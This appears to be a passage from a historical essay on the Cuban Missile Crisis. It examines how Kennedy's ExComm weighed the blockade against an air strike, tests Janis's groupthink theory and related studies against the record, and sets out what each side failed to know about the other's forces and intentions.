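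This version of the blockade would have left the missiles in Cuba and relied on the threat of retaliation to keep anyone from firing them. By 19 October the advisers were treating the blockade as the first step in getting the missiles out, which is much harder for a blockade to achieve.

They also had to fit the plan, which had been a few sentences long three days earlier, into a legal and diplomatic timetable. Leonard Meeker, the State Department lawyer who wrote the account in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), told the others that a "defensive quarantine" would be a use of force under the United Nations Charter. The best justification he could offer was a vote by the American republics under the Rio Treaty, their mutual defence pact. Martin thought he could get 14 votes immediately and perhaps 18 or 19 within a day. Robert Kennedy worried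 about what would happen to the president if Martin was wrong. Later that day Thompson said that at least 24 hours must pass between the announcement and the first interception, so that Moscow could send instructions to its captains.

### Two groups and two plans

McNamara had also complained on the first evening that nobody had thought through the consequences of any option. He asked the State and Defense Departments to write down the alternatives and their likely results that night, including both views wherever they disagreed. Several papers from that week survive. The U.S. Department of State's *October 1962*, a list of official documents, includes ten pages on a limited strike, six on a blockade and nine on an invasion. Sorensen wrote a two-page list of questions that the government should be ready to answer if an attack risked nuclear war.

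The advisers still disagreed after putting their options in writing. *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* records three courses from that morning's meeting (political action, a limited blockade and a full strike) and a tentative presidential decision for the blockade. Bundy then reopened the question. He said that after a sleepless night he doubted the group was serving the president well by recommending only a blockade, which would not remove the missiles. Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor also wanted a strike. McNamara and Robert Kennedy wanted a blockade, and Ball said he was wavering.

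Around one o'clock Rusk stopped the debate. He said the decision belonged to the president, and the group's duty was to give him fully worked-out alternatives. The advisers then split into groups. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior diplomat, took charge of the blockade plan with Thompson, Martin, Meeker and two senior Pentagon officials, Roswell Gilpatric and Paul Nitze. Bundy took the air strike plan with Dillon, Acheson and Taylor, all of whom had argued for a strike that morning. McCone asked to be excused because of his position in intelligence. Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, started in Johnson's group and later visited Bundy's, possibly to act as devil's advocate.

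The groups worked apart until four o'clock, then met to go through each plan. They began with Johnson's blockade plan, which was further along, and spent about two hours on it. His group answered some of the criticisms and changed the plan to meet others. At about six they turned to Bundy's plan for an air strike. Bundy remarked that the afternoon had been more fun while his side was poking holes in the blockade. They spent little more than half an hour on his plan.

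Robert Kennedy's memoir describes a tidier procedure, in which each group outlined the speech the president would have to give, then swapped papers with the other group, criticised them and returned them to be improved. Meeker's record mentions no formal swap, but it reports Sorensen saying he had heard enough to start drafting a speech, and a draft announcing an air strike also exists. A speech is a good test of a plan because the president has to give reasons that allies and enemies will hear. After an air strike, the president would have had to justify an attack that had already killed people, but when announcing a blockade he could still ask Khrushchev to act.

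That afternoon, the blockade plan got about four times as much criticism as the air strike plan. Johnson's group used criticism to improve its plan, so the imbalance probably helped the blockade. The air strike plan went back to the president with less work done on it.

McNamara's change of position seems to have mattered more than any detail of either plan. That morning Taylor had said that it was "now or never" for an air strike, because the missiles would be operational within a few days, and that choosing a blockade therefore meant abandoning the strike. In the afternoon McNamara and others from the military side began to say that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. This made the blockade much easier to support, because choosing it no longer meant giving up the strike. According to Meeker, Robert Kennedy took particular note of what they said. He had earlier spoken against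 a surprise attack and then for eliminating the Soviet threat immediately, but by the end of the day he firmly favoured a blockade as the first step.

The choice was still open on the morning of 20 October, when Taylor told the other Chiefs that the president might want to attack as early as the next day (U.S. Department of State, *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*). Kennedy met his National Security Council at 2:30 that afternoon and in effect chose the blockade before the meeting ended.

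Malin's notes of the Presidium contain no sign that Moscow set two groups to work against each other. Late at night, Khrushchev listed possible American moves and his own replies aloud, and his colleagues responded. He may also have had staff papers that Malin did not mention.

### What an air strike would miss

Kennedy asked on the first morning how effective a strike could be, and a speaker, probably Taylor, told him it would never be 100 percent. By that evening McNamara estimated that hitting just the missiles and a possible nuclear store would take at least 50 to 100 sorties (flights by single aircraft). The Chiefs' rough plan for a wider attack called for up to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. Bundy said "Proving a negative is a hell of a job," worrying about how anyone would know afterwards that no missiles were left.

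The generals also doubted that bombing would destroy all the missiles, but concluded that the United States should use more force. General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief of staff, told Kennedy on 19 October that nobody could be sure of getting every missile until American troops occupied the island. According to TIME, he called "the full gamut of military action" the lowest-risk course.

On 21 October Kennedy questioned General Sweeney about the plan of attack. The Americans assumed that there were about 48 missiles in Cuba but had found only about 30, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* records that McNamara and Taylor told the president a strike could not guarantee the destruction of all the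 missiles. When Taylor asked the Chiefs that afternoon about the chances of getting the known targets, LeMay answered 90 percent, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

If LeMay was right, and if 90 percent of the targets meant 90 percent of the located missiles, the attack would have destroyed about 27 missiles and left about 21. Most of those 21 would have been missiles that no photograph had shown, so better bombing would not have helped much. Soviet crews might not have been able to fire all of them, but Kennedy had no way to know how many they could fire.

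Kennedy had chosen the blockade the day before, so these figures were not the reason for his choice, but they did make it harder to reverse. Everyone at the meeting on 21 October also agreed that any military action must include an invasion and occupation of Cuba. This ruled out Bundy's small, clean strike, and anyone who still wanted to bomb was now also proposing to invade.

The table compares the options as the advisers could have judged them that week.

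| Option | Could Kennedy reverse it? | Time for the other side to answer | Next step if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Yes, but acting later would mean facing operational missiles | No deadline | Live with the missiles or attack them later |
| Diplomacy with Khrushchev | Partly; he could not regain surprise | Days or weeks | Blockade, or a strike on a warned enemy |
| Message to Castro | Partly; he could not regain surprise | 24 hours in Martin's version | The same |
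| Blockade | Yes; he could tighten, loosen or lift it | At least 24 hours before the first interception | A wider embargo, then a strike or invasion against missiles that might be ready |
| Limited strike | No | None before the bombs fell | More strikes, a blockade, perhaps invasion |
| Wide strike | No | None before the bombs fell | Invasion |
| Invasion | No | About a week, under bombardment | Wider war |

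The blockade comes out well on the first two counts. Its weakness is in the last column.

### The danger that dropped out of the conversation

Gibson, the sociologist who compared the minutes with the tapes, built his explanation of the decision on that weakness. In *Avoiding catastrophe* (2011), he tries to explain how the group settled on one option when all of them looked bad. Suppose an adviser had followed the blockade through to the end. The ships turn back, but the missiles already in Cuba stay, and Soviet crews finish work on them. The United States then has to attack missiles that are ready to fire, and some of them reach American cities. In this scenario, the blockade leads to the same attack as the air strike option, but at a worse time. Gibson argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade only because the advisers stopped talking about this outcome.

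He reached this conclusion by studying how people talk. Steyer and Laroche (2013), in *Book review*, explain that for his book *Talk at the Brink* he narrowed more than twenty hours of recordings to about five and transcribed them afresh, using the methods of conversation analysis, which examines things like who speaks next and who interrupts whom. Nobody can claim to have witnessed the future, so a prediction persuades people only if each step seems to follow from the last. If one step goes missing, the story can end somewhere else. Gibson calls this "suppression", and it does not require anyone to hide anything deliberately. He identifies five forms of it:

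- Omission: nobody mentions the danger, although it bears on what they are discussing.
- Self-censorship: a speaker approaches the danger and stops short of saying it.
- Ambiguation: a speaker refers to it so vaguely that listeners can take it for something milder.
- Uptake failure: someone says it, but the next speakers respond to something else, perhaps because two people were talking at once.
- Interdiction: someone interrupts or changes the subject before the story reaches its bad ending.

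McNamara's presentation on the evening of 16 October shows how this could happen. He rejected diplomacy partly because it "almost stops subsequent military action", since he said starting a fight would be too dangerous once the Soviets had a nuclear capability in Cuba. The blockade he described next would also give Soviet crews time to finish their work, but he said only that it had "some major defects", and nobody asked what they were. The vague phrase fits Gibson's idea of ambiguation, and the silence that followed fits omission. However, McNamara's blockade did not yet involve attacking the missiles later, so he had less reason to mention that danger.

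The argument of 19 October fits Gibson's account better. Taylor stated the danger plainly in the morning, McNamara contradicted him in the afternoon, and Meeker records no one asking how a strike that would soon be too dangerous could also be a fallback. That looks like uptake failure, though Meeker condensed a whole day into a few pages and may have left out the reply. He also records someone saying that afternoon that operational missiles would put the United States more directly "under the gun" than ever before. The advisers still knew the missiles would soon be ready, but they seem to have stopped connecting that fact with their plan to bomb later.

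Gibson's harshest judgement, as Steyer and Laroche report it, is that the group stopped looking for a solution to the missiles and tried instead to appear to have one. McNamara's remark about a package to meet "the action requirement" supports this judgement more than one might expect.

The political scientist Frank Harvey doubts that conversational detail explains the decision. One reason for doubt is that, as Dobbs notes, the president's most confidential exchanges with his brother mostly went unrecorded. On the morning of 19 October, Bundy and Robert Kennedy each told the group that they had just spoken to the president, then argued for opposite policies. What he said to each of them may have mattered more than who interrupted whom in the Cabinet Room.

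Fear may also have shaped which option each man favoured, whether or not he voiced it. In *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, Kim and Martín (2021) followed Kennedy, Bundy, Taylor, Rusk and McNamara through the meetings of 16 to 20 October. They conclude that each man's view of whether the Soviets could feasibly retaliate with nuclear weapons was a crucial predictor of the policy he favoured. Kim and Martín acknowledge that a single case is a weak design. Treating each man at each meeting as a separate observation only partly fixes that, since the men were listening to one another. Still, their explanation does not require anyone to have suppressed his views, because an adviser could prefer the blockade out of fear of nuclear retaliation and hope never to reach the later strike.

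The two accounts can both be partly true. Fear could explain why the advisers moved away from bombing, but not how they became comfortable with a plan that might end in bombing. Gibson's evidence is good on the second question. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants leaders to discuss every risk in full, because if the advisers had dwelt on the dangers of a later attack, some might have gone back to demanding an immediate one.

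### What never got a proper hearing

On the first evening, Kennedy dismissed Rusk's suggestion of a message to Castro in one sentence, saying he didn't think it had "much in it". Rusk himself put the chance of Castro breaking with Moscow at perhaps one in a hundred. Robert Kennedy suggested announcing the discovery while planes circled over the missile sites, ready to bomb if anyone moved the missiles. Taylor replied that the missiles could be hidden under trees almost at once. Bundy considered sending a battalion of paratroopers after an air strike to make sure the missiles were destroyed, then agreed with McNamara that it was probably a bad idea.

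The group gave up some of these ideas for good reasons and lost track of others. The U.S. Department of State's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* records that on 16 October the Marine Corps commandant, David Shoup, favoured demanding that the Soviets remove the missiles or see the United States destroy them. The Chiefs agreed instead to gather more intelligence and then attack by surprise. That evening Kennedy wondered about having his brother warn the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, in general terms, without revealing what Washington knew, but worried that this would lose a week. Sorensen twice asked how it would, and the conversation drifted to what Dobrynin knew.

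Doing nothing fared worst, even though McNamara and the president both doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. Robert Kennedy called doing nothing "unthinkable" on 19 October, and nobody in Meeker's record disagreed. The advisers also had little idea what would follow a successful attack. When Meeker asked who would govern Cuba after an air strike, there was a pause before Martin said Castro might fall.

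A negotiated settlement had supporters but no working group. McNamara said more than once on 19 October that the United States would have to give up at least its own missile bases in Italy and Turkey to get the missiles removed from Cuba. Stevenson arrived at about half past six that evening, about half an hour before the meeting ended, and said that the group needed a plan for what came after the blockade. He suggested demilitarising Cuba under international supervision, perhaps with guarantees of its neutrality and UN observers to check compliance.

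## Dissent, leadership and whether good process produced the result

Robert Kennedy complained to his brother that Stevenson was not tough enough to represent the United States at the United Nations during the crisis. The president disagreed, saying that Stevenson had made an argument that needed stating, knowing that people might call him an appeaser, and that "nobody else had the guts to do it". Elizabeth Cohn tells this story in her chapter of Nathan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (1992). The president evidently valued an unpopular opinion, but he also seems to have thought that other advisers had similar doubts and kept them quiet.

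### Janis's theory

In *Group think*, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. He modelled the word on the Newspeak of George Orwell's *1984* and meant it to sound unpleasant. He got the idea while reading about the Bay of Pigs and wondering how such able men had approved such a bad plan.

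James Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the theory and the research on it. Janis began with four conditions that make groupthink likely: a cohesive group, isolation from outside opinion, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, and the lack of a methodical way of deciding. By 1982 he had added members with similar beliefs, high stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem. He also listed eight symptoms:

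- The members feel invulnerable.
- They explain away warnings together.
- They take their own morality for granted.
- They hold a crude stereotype of the enemy.
- They put pressure on anyone who disagrees.
- They censor their own doubts.
- They mistake silence for unanimity.
- Some of them act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group.

Janis found this pattern at the Bay of Pigs, before Pearl Harbor, and in the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. His two examples of good decision-making were the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. The missile crisis made an attractive contrast with the Bay of Pigs because Kennedy and many of the same men had handled both, eighteen months apart. This suggested that the results might have differed so much because of how the men had worked.

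### What Kennedy changed

Janis credited four changes in particular. The president stayed away from some meetings, he gave certain advisers the job of criticising, he brought in outside experts, and the members set aside their rank.

Robert Kennedy wrote that the president stayed away from meetings so that people would not tell him what they thought he wanted to hear. Stern, in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this demonstrably false. The president missed meetings only while he was away campaigning, and Stern says he never deliberately avoided one when he was in Washington.

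President Kennedy's absence may have helped. On the evening of 16 October, the advisers discussed McNamara's blockade properly only after the president had left the room. But they could not forget him entirely, because his brother Robert was also an adviser. According to Cohn, one participant recalled that "we all knew little brother was watching" and keeping a list of where everyone stood.

Robert Kennedy was also supposed to be one of the critics, along with Sorensen, and in the first days he did ask hard questions. But Sorensen recalled that on Friday, 19 October, the president told him he was counting on the two of them "to pull the group together quickly", since he wanted to act by Sunday. The president had now asked the two men who were meant to test the group's reasoning to get it to agree on a blockade.

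Kennedy did seek advice outside the ExComm. He spoke to Charles Bohlen, an expert on the Soviet Union, to the former defence secretary Robert Lovett, and to John McCloy, a Republican who advised him on disarmament. He also met Acheson alone for an hour. Cohn points out that Kennedy asked Stevenson to stay in Washington and urged Bohlen to put off a trip to France. Both men were sceptical of an attack, whereas McCloy, whom Kennedy let leave for Germany as planned, wanted drastic action. This is only weak evidence that Kennedy was choosing advice to suit himself, because on 16 October he was still leaning towards an air strike, so Stevenson and Bohlen disagreed with him.

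Suspended rank has the best support of the four. Dillon, the treasury secretary, argued about military timing, and a speechwriter questioned Secretary of State Rusk's colleagues on diplomacy. Acheson, a former secretary of state, found the meetings "repetitive, leaderless, and a waste of time", which is fairly good evidence that nobody was deferring to seniority. Even so, Rusk used his position on the 19th to stop the argument and send people off to write plans.

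### Was the group deciding anything?

Cohn argues more broadly that Kennedy used the ExComm to build support for a decision he had already made. On 1 October, two weeks before the U-2 photographed the missiles, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs decided to alert the commander of the Atlantic Fleet to prepare for a blockade, and ships began moving into position two days later. Cohn thinks the president may have favoured a blockade before the ExComm met. According to Sorensen, the president supported a blockade by 18 October, and the group went on arguing until the afternoon of the 20th. When the advisers brought written recommendations the next day, as Robert Kennedy had asked them to, the president declined to collect them.

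Kennedy's aide Kenneth O'Donnell asked him on the 19th what he would do if he couldn't get a consensus. As O'Donnell remembered it, Kennedy answered, "I'll make my own decision anyway." On the 22nd, Kennedy told his advisers to regard the blockade as a consensus they had all helped reach.

The tapes contradict the first part of Cohn's case, since Kennedy said on 16 October that he was certainly going to bomb the missiles. The blockade plan is weak evidence of what he wanted, because the military had also drawn up plans for air strikes and an invasion. Her later dates are more convincing. Kennedy probably did settle on a blockade by Thursday and spend the next two days persuading others, although a State Department study that Cohn cites found some advisers thought an air strike remained possible until Sunday morning.

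That leaves Tuesday to Thursday as the time when the group could have changed the president's mind, and it seems to have done so. The historian Mark White shows from the transcripts that several people helped persuade him. McNamara introduced the blockade. Ball was the first to compare a surprise attack with Pearl Harbor, an argument that Robert Kennedy later took up. On the 18th Thompson became the blockade's leading advocate. He argued that it would lead to negotiations and got the president to think about it more deeply.

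Kennedy had announced his preference within about an hour, and laboratory research makes it more impressive that his advisers argued him out of it. According to Esser, experiments have found only weak evidence that cohesive groups decide badly, but fairly consistent evidence that a directive leader does harm. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups whose leader announced a preferred solution early tended to adopt it, even though their members privately agreed with it less.

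### Kennedy against his advisers

By 27 October the positions had reversed. Khrushchev was asking the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey, Kennedy was inclined to agree, and nearly everyone in the ExComm resisted an outright trade. Stern finds that Robert Kennedy led the opposition on the tapes and worried about looking weak. McNamara wanted to escalate so that Cuba and the Soviet Union would be "damned sure" an attack was coming. On 19 October, all of the Joint Chiefs had pressed the president to bomb or invade. He told O'Donnell that if he did what the generals wanted, nobody would be alive afterwards to tell them they had been wrong.

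Some historians conclude from this that Kennedy saved the peace in spite of the ExComm. Laurence Chang's chapter in Nathan's collection cautions that most of the advisers did not know what Robert Kennedy was privately telling the Soviet ambassador about the missiles in Turkey. Chang thinks they would have resisted a trade less if they had known. The president was therefore partly responsible for his own isolation, because he withheld information that might have brought them closer to his position.

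The group also helped persuade Kennedy that day to answer Khrushchev's first letter and ignore the demand about Turkey in the second. He hesitated, but agreed at least partly because almost all his advisers thought it might work. White finds that Nitze, Bundy and Sorensen were all leaning that way in the morning session before Robert Kennedy, who later claimed the idea, had spoken. White calls the outcome a team effort, which is fair for the first week and the wording of the reply, but less so for the willingness to give up the Jupiters, because Kennedy maintained that position against most of the team.

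A well-run group does not always give good advice. The ExComm's open argument helped move Kennedy away from bombing on 18 October, but in an equally open argument on the 27th, his advisers pressed him to take a harder line. That day he mainly needed them to accept being overruled.

### Scoring the process

Janis had only a handful of cases, and he knew how each had ended when he chose it. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) tried to address these weaknesses by scoring the decision-making in 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973 for seven errors. Outside experts gave each outcome separate ratings for its effect on vital American interests and on international conflict. Crises with more errors tended to end worse on both measures.

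David Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises in the 1987 study. He questioned the study's criteria as well as its conclusions, and found serious problems that he traced chiefly to its sources, which looked incomplete beside newer evidence. The older sources were often written by Kennedy's friends. The newer evidence included transcripts of the 27 October meetings, which came out the winter after the study with an introduction by Welch and Blight, *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied to Welch in the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

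The evidence now available shows how scorers could disagree. The table compares the ExComm's conduct, mostly in the first week, with the seven errors.

| Error | Signs that the ExComm made it | Signs that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Considering too few options | Nobody worked up a negotiated settlement, and Kennedy dismissed an approach to Castro in a sentence | Almost every option came up on the first day |
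| Leaving the goals unclear | McNamara's first blockade would have met the demand for "action" and left the missiles in place | McNamara said openly that the problem was mainly political |
| Not examining the risks of the preferred choice | The advisers largely stopped discussing what a later attack on finished missiles would mean | They criticised the blockade plan for about two hours |
| Not reconsidering rejected options | Robert Kennedy called doing nothing "unthinkable" on 19 October, and Meeker recorded no objection | Bundy argued for doing nothing on 18 October and reopened the case for an air strike on the 19th |
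| Searching poorly for information | The Joint Chiefs opposed low-level flights, to protect the secret | Kennedy questioned the general who would command the strike |
| Handling information with bias | On 16 October they did not seriously consider that Khrushchev might be defending Cuba | They did discuss several other motives |
| Not planning for failure | They had not settled how a blockade would remove the missiles | The armed forces stayed ready to bomb and invade |

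A scorer could use this table to defend either a low count or a fairly high one. The third row looks most damaging because it concerns the option Kennedy chose.

Scorers tend to judge the process more kindly because they know how the crisis ended. If Kennedy had invaded after the blockade failed, and a Soviet officer had used a tactical nuclear weapon on the landing force, historians would cite the one-sentence dismissal of the message to Castro as a textbook case of a closed mind. They would probably also say that Bundy had doubts on the 19th and his colleagues overrode them. Because the crisis ended peacefully, people cite Bundy's change of mind as a sign of healthy debate. A critic in The Psychologist objects to a similar habit of calling any group process groupthink if it came before a bad result, which makes the theory impossible to disprove.

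Asking different people to rate the process and the outcome helps only a little, because anyone who scores the decisions of October 1962 already knows that there was no nuclear war, and so did the writers of their source books. Philip Tetlock and colleagues faced the same problem in 1992, in what Esser considers the most rigorous study of the historical cases. They described the group dynamics of ten decisions as portrayed in books and articles, and confirmed that the missile crisis belonged with Janis's good cases. If those books and articles relied on the same flattering memoirs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

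One disputed crisis out of 19 has only a limited effect on the statistics. But if the best-documented case looks different once better sources appear, some of the other 18 might too.

Later research supports the general link between process and outcome. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, so the missile crisis could not affect their result. They surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the outcomes and coded the process from case studies. How the group was structured and how it handled information were both related to the outcome, while the situation the leaders faced mattered very little. This answers the objection to the 1987 study that easy crises might produce both calm discussion and good outcomes. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which builds on the 19 earlier crises, lists the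 lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and of methodical procedures among the main conditions behind the errors.

Careful procedure probably improves a leader's chances across many decisions, but that does not mean it produced the result in October 1962, which also depended on luck and on what Khrushchev decided.

### A shared mistake about Berlin

The independent historian Lubna Qureshi challenged Janis's favourable view of the ExComm at the American Historical Association's annual meeting in January 2026. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Qureshi (2026) argues that false premises guided the group throughout. In her account, Kennedy's administration assumed that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba as part of a wider plot against West Berlin, when he was responding to the American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. She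 adds that the group punished dissent. Stevenson favoured a peaceful solution short of a blockade, and the White House smeared him as an appeaser like Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had made concessions to Hitler.

Qureshi is largely right about the premise. Chang notes that the State Department told American ambassadors on 24 October that it suspected a coming "showdown on Berlin", but few historians now think Berlin was Khrushchev's main reason for sending the missiles. Still, a group can share a mistake without any pressure to agree. The advisers had no direct information about what the Kremlin wanted, and on the first day they also guessed that Khrushchev might be trying to catch up cheaply in missiles or to test American resolve. Before calling the mistake groupthink, one would want evidence that somebody doubted the Berlin theory and kept quiet.

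Her point about Stevenson is stronger evidence of groupthink. He made his case to the president despite the hostility towards him, but that hostility may well have silenced others. Kennedy's remark about nobody else having the guts suggests that he thought so too.

Clark McCauley, whose 1989 study Esser summarises, offers a good way to reconcile Qureshi with Janis by splitting the crisis into two decisions. The advisers first agreed, quickly and with little argument, that they must take some military action, and McCauley counts this as groupthink. They then argued carefully about which action to take. This fits the record fairly well, since the debate over the blockade lasted for days, but the first agreement was not unanimous. In a note he dictated late on 18 October, Kennedy recorded that Bundy had argued against any action because he feared a Soviet reprisal against Berlin. Bundy switched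 to supporting an air strike the next day.

McCauley's counts also raise a problem for Janis. Using his own list of eight conditions for groupthink, McCauley found five in the careful missile crisis decision, the same number as at the Bay of Pigs. The conditions may make groupthink more likely, but no one could have used the count to predict which of Kennedy's two Cuban decisions would go well.

### The Presidium and the palm trees

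The Presidium, which is not regarded as a model of open debate, approved the deployment in May 1962 with only Mikoyan openly opposed. The plan depended on secrecy, because Khrushchev wanted the missiles in place before the Americans found out.

The Soviet military badly misjudged whether the missiles could be hidden, as the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok have shown from newly released Soviet files. Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink* reprints the opening of their article. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov commanded the Soviet missile forces, but he was an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. He travelled to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert to put the proposal to Castro, and on his return he told Khrushchev that the island's many palm trees would hide the missiles.

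About seven weeks later, in July, Major-General Statsenko flew over the chosen areas by helicopter. The palms stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground. He and the officers with him immediately told their superiors that the trees would not hide the missiles. The warning apparently never reached Khrushchev, and the deployment went ahead.

The same files record many smaller failures. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, which introduces the documents, describes equipment that corroded in the tropical climate, fuses that failed and generators that cut out. Officers asked for replacements through the spring and summer, and Moscow did nothing until August. Radchenko and Zubok call the whole operation a badly thought-out gamble that needed "improbably good luck" to succeed.

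Janis's theory explains only part of this. Mikoyan's isolation in May looks like the pressure to agree that Janis described, although the evidence is thin. The palm-tree report was a different failure, in the chain of command below the Presidium, where officers apparently did not want to pass bad news up. Better discussion in the Presidium would not have helped much if everyone there believed Biryuzov. Kennedy had an advantage here because he questioned General Sweeney about the air strike in person.

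Yet the same body, working in much the same way, also chose to retreat. In October its members unanimously backed the recall of the ships, and by the 25th Khrushchev was ready to dismantle the missiles. Malin's notes record no open disagreement over either step, though they are too fragmentary to prove that nobody objected.

The link between process and outcome could still hold if one treats the deployment and the retreat as a single decision. The Presidium approved a reckless plan after little debate and had to abandon it publicly five months later. Herek and colleagues rated outcomes by how a crisis affected a country's own interests, so by their measure this would be a bad process with a bad result.

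But Khrushchev gave way before a war started, which mattered most to everyone else, and his dominance probably made that easier. He had to change only his own mind, and no strong faction seems to have been ready to accuse him of weakness that week, whereas Kennedy hid part of his bargain from most of his advisers. A body that follows its leader can reverse course quickly if he sees the danger, but it is unlikely to stop him if he doesn't. The danger was obvious in October, when the American fleet was at sea and Khrushchev had Kennedy's speech in front of him, but in May somebody had to point it out, and the one member who openly objected was overruled.

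## What each side got wrong about the other

Better debate in Washington or Moscow could have corrected only some of the mistakes of October 1962, because each side lacked important facts about the other. For twelve days, Kennedy's advisers discussed invading Cuba without knowing that the Soviet troops there had nuclear weapons to use against a landing. Khrushchev had spent the summer building a missile base in Cuba, believing that Kennedy would tolerate it.

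| Subject | What the other side believed | What was true | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | Washington: 6,000 to 8,000 on 20 October 1962, about 22,000 by February 1963 | 41,902 on 24 October | 1987, with the exact figure in 1994 |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Washington: some launchers, probably no nuclear warheads | 98 warheads | Partly in 1992, the rest over the following years |
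| Warheads for the long-range missiles | Washington: probably there, but nobody could find them | 36 in Cuba from 4 October, 24 more on a ship in port | From 1992 |
| Nuclear torpedoes | Washington: no suspicion of any | One on each of four submarines | By 2002 |
| Khrushchev's motives | Washington: mainly Berlin | Mixed, with Cuba's defence and the missile gap probably ahead of Berlin | Still disputed |
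| Kennedy's willingness to invade | Moscow: a threat to Cuba, but a president who would accept finished missiles | He had decided against invading in March, but was preparing to by late October | Cuban intelligence had hints in 1962; the tapes came out from 1996 |
| Castro's independence | Moscow: an ally who would follow its lead | He gave his own orders to fire and tried to keep the nuclear weapons | Moscow found out in November 1962 |

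These errors had different causes. Some facts never reached the other side, and some reached it too late to change a plan. In other cases the information was available, but people misread it because they misunderstood how their opponent thought.

### What nobody could see

The clearest case of missing information is that nobody on the American side knew each Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, even though the US Navy knew so much else about them. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history published by the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, describes how the Navy followed the submarines. They reported home in radio bursts lasting about seven tenths of a second. A secret American system called Boresight recorded the bursts so that operators could work out afterwards which direction they had come from, and stations from Florida to Iceland compared their bearings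 to locate the submarines. The Navy closely tracked three of the four, but it could not learn from radio bearings what weapons they carried.

American intelligence never detected a nuclear warhead in Cuba. The freighter *Indigirka* had delivered the 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles on 4 October, ten days before the U-2 photographed the launch sites. These dates come from Soviet military documents released by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University. Dobbs later reviewed the American aerial photographs and found that analysts had never located the bunkers where the warheads were stored.

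The planners correctly assumed that the missile warheads had arrived. But according to DeLanzo, in *Managing the Next Great Power Crisis*, the hardliners who first pressed for an invasion believed the Soviet forces had no warheads yet. Warheads had already arrived by the first day of the debate, and by 27 October the Soviet missile division could fire from all 24 of its launchers.

### A photograph that reached the planners late

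On 25 October an American plane photographed a launcher for the Luna, a short-range rocket that the Americans called the Frog. Two days later the CIA told Kennedy in his daily intelligence summary that the rocket could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The CIA did not suggest in that item that nuclear warheads might be in Cuba.

The Joint Chiefs' conclusions reached Kennedy on 2 November, five days after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles. In a memorandum that Heitchue quotes, Taylor told the president that they had to accept the possibility of nuclear weapons being used against an invasion, though he thought this unlikely. If it happened, American forces might lose "very heavily at the outset", but their nuclear reply would be quick and devastating. He called the existing invasion plan adequate. If Kennedy had attacked on Monday 29 October, as the Chiefs recommended,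 the memorandum would have arrived on the fifth day of bombing, shortly before the troops were due to land.

Taylor also mistakenly wrote as though "Cuban leaders" would decide whether to use the weapons. They belonged to the Soviet forces under General Pliev, and one of his officers, Nikolai Beloborodov, was in charge of the nuclear warheads.

Only 12 of the 98 tactical warheads were for the Luna. Six were bombs for Il-28 aircraft, and the other 80 were for the FKR, a cruise missile with a range of 111 miles. The National Security Archive says that American analysts mistook the FKR for the Sopka, a coastal-defence missile with a conventional warhead. Heitchue thinks they identified the FKR correctly, but the intelligence item he quotes mentions only the Luna, so the Archive's version seems more likely.

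Even the 1992 disclosure was incomplete. Gribkov, the Soviet general who made it, mentioned nine Luna warheads. He later said he had left out the cruise missiles and the bombs because he was not sure what was still secret.

### What an invasion would have met

On the afternoon of 27 October, after gunners in Cuba had fired on American reconnaissance planes, McNamara told the ExComm that this ruled out a limited strike. "So the military plan now is basically invasion," he said, according to Stern's transcript of the tape in History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*. The Pentagon expected an invasion to cause about 18,500 American casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons.

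The landing force would have met a Soviet army of nearly 42,000, including at least 10,000 trained combat troops. Soviet planners had placed the Luna rockets to cover the beaches where they expected the Americans to land. The cruise missiles threatened the fleet offshore and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Fursenko and Naftali, whose book Heitchue summarises, thought one of these missiles could destroy an aircraft carrier group.

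Participants later disagreed about whether the Soviets would have used their tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion. McNamara said they "almost surely" would have. Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, saw only an outside chance that an enterprising officer would fire one in the confusion of battle. Beloborodov said that the Americans would have had ten times the conventional strength, and that tactical nuclear weapons were the only way to stop a massive assault. His argument is hard to dismiss, although it is still disputed whether local commanders could have fired without permission from Moscow. Even if the chance was as small as Gribkov thought, an invasion would have been a terrible risk, and Kennedy would have ordered it without knowing that the risk existed.

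The United States had not settled how its invasion force would be armed. According to McNamara, the force would not have carried tactical nuclear weapons, although its commander had asked for them. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, remembered that the Army's plan included them but thought they would have stayed well to the rear. Wherever they were kept, Taylor promised nuclear retaliation in his memorandum.

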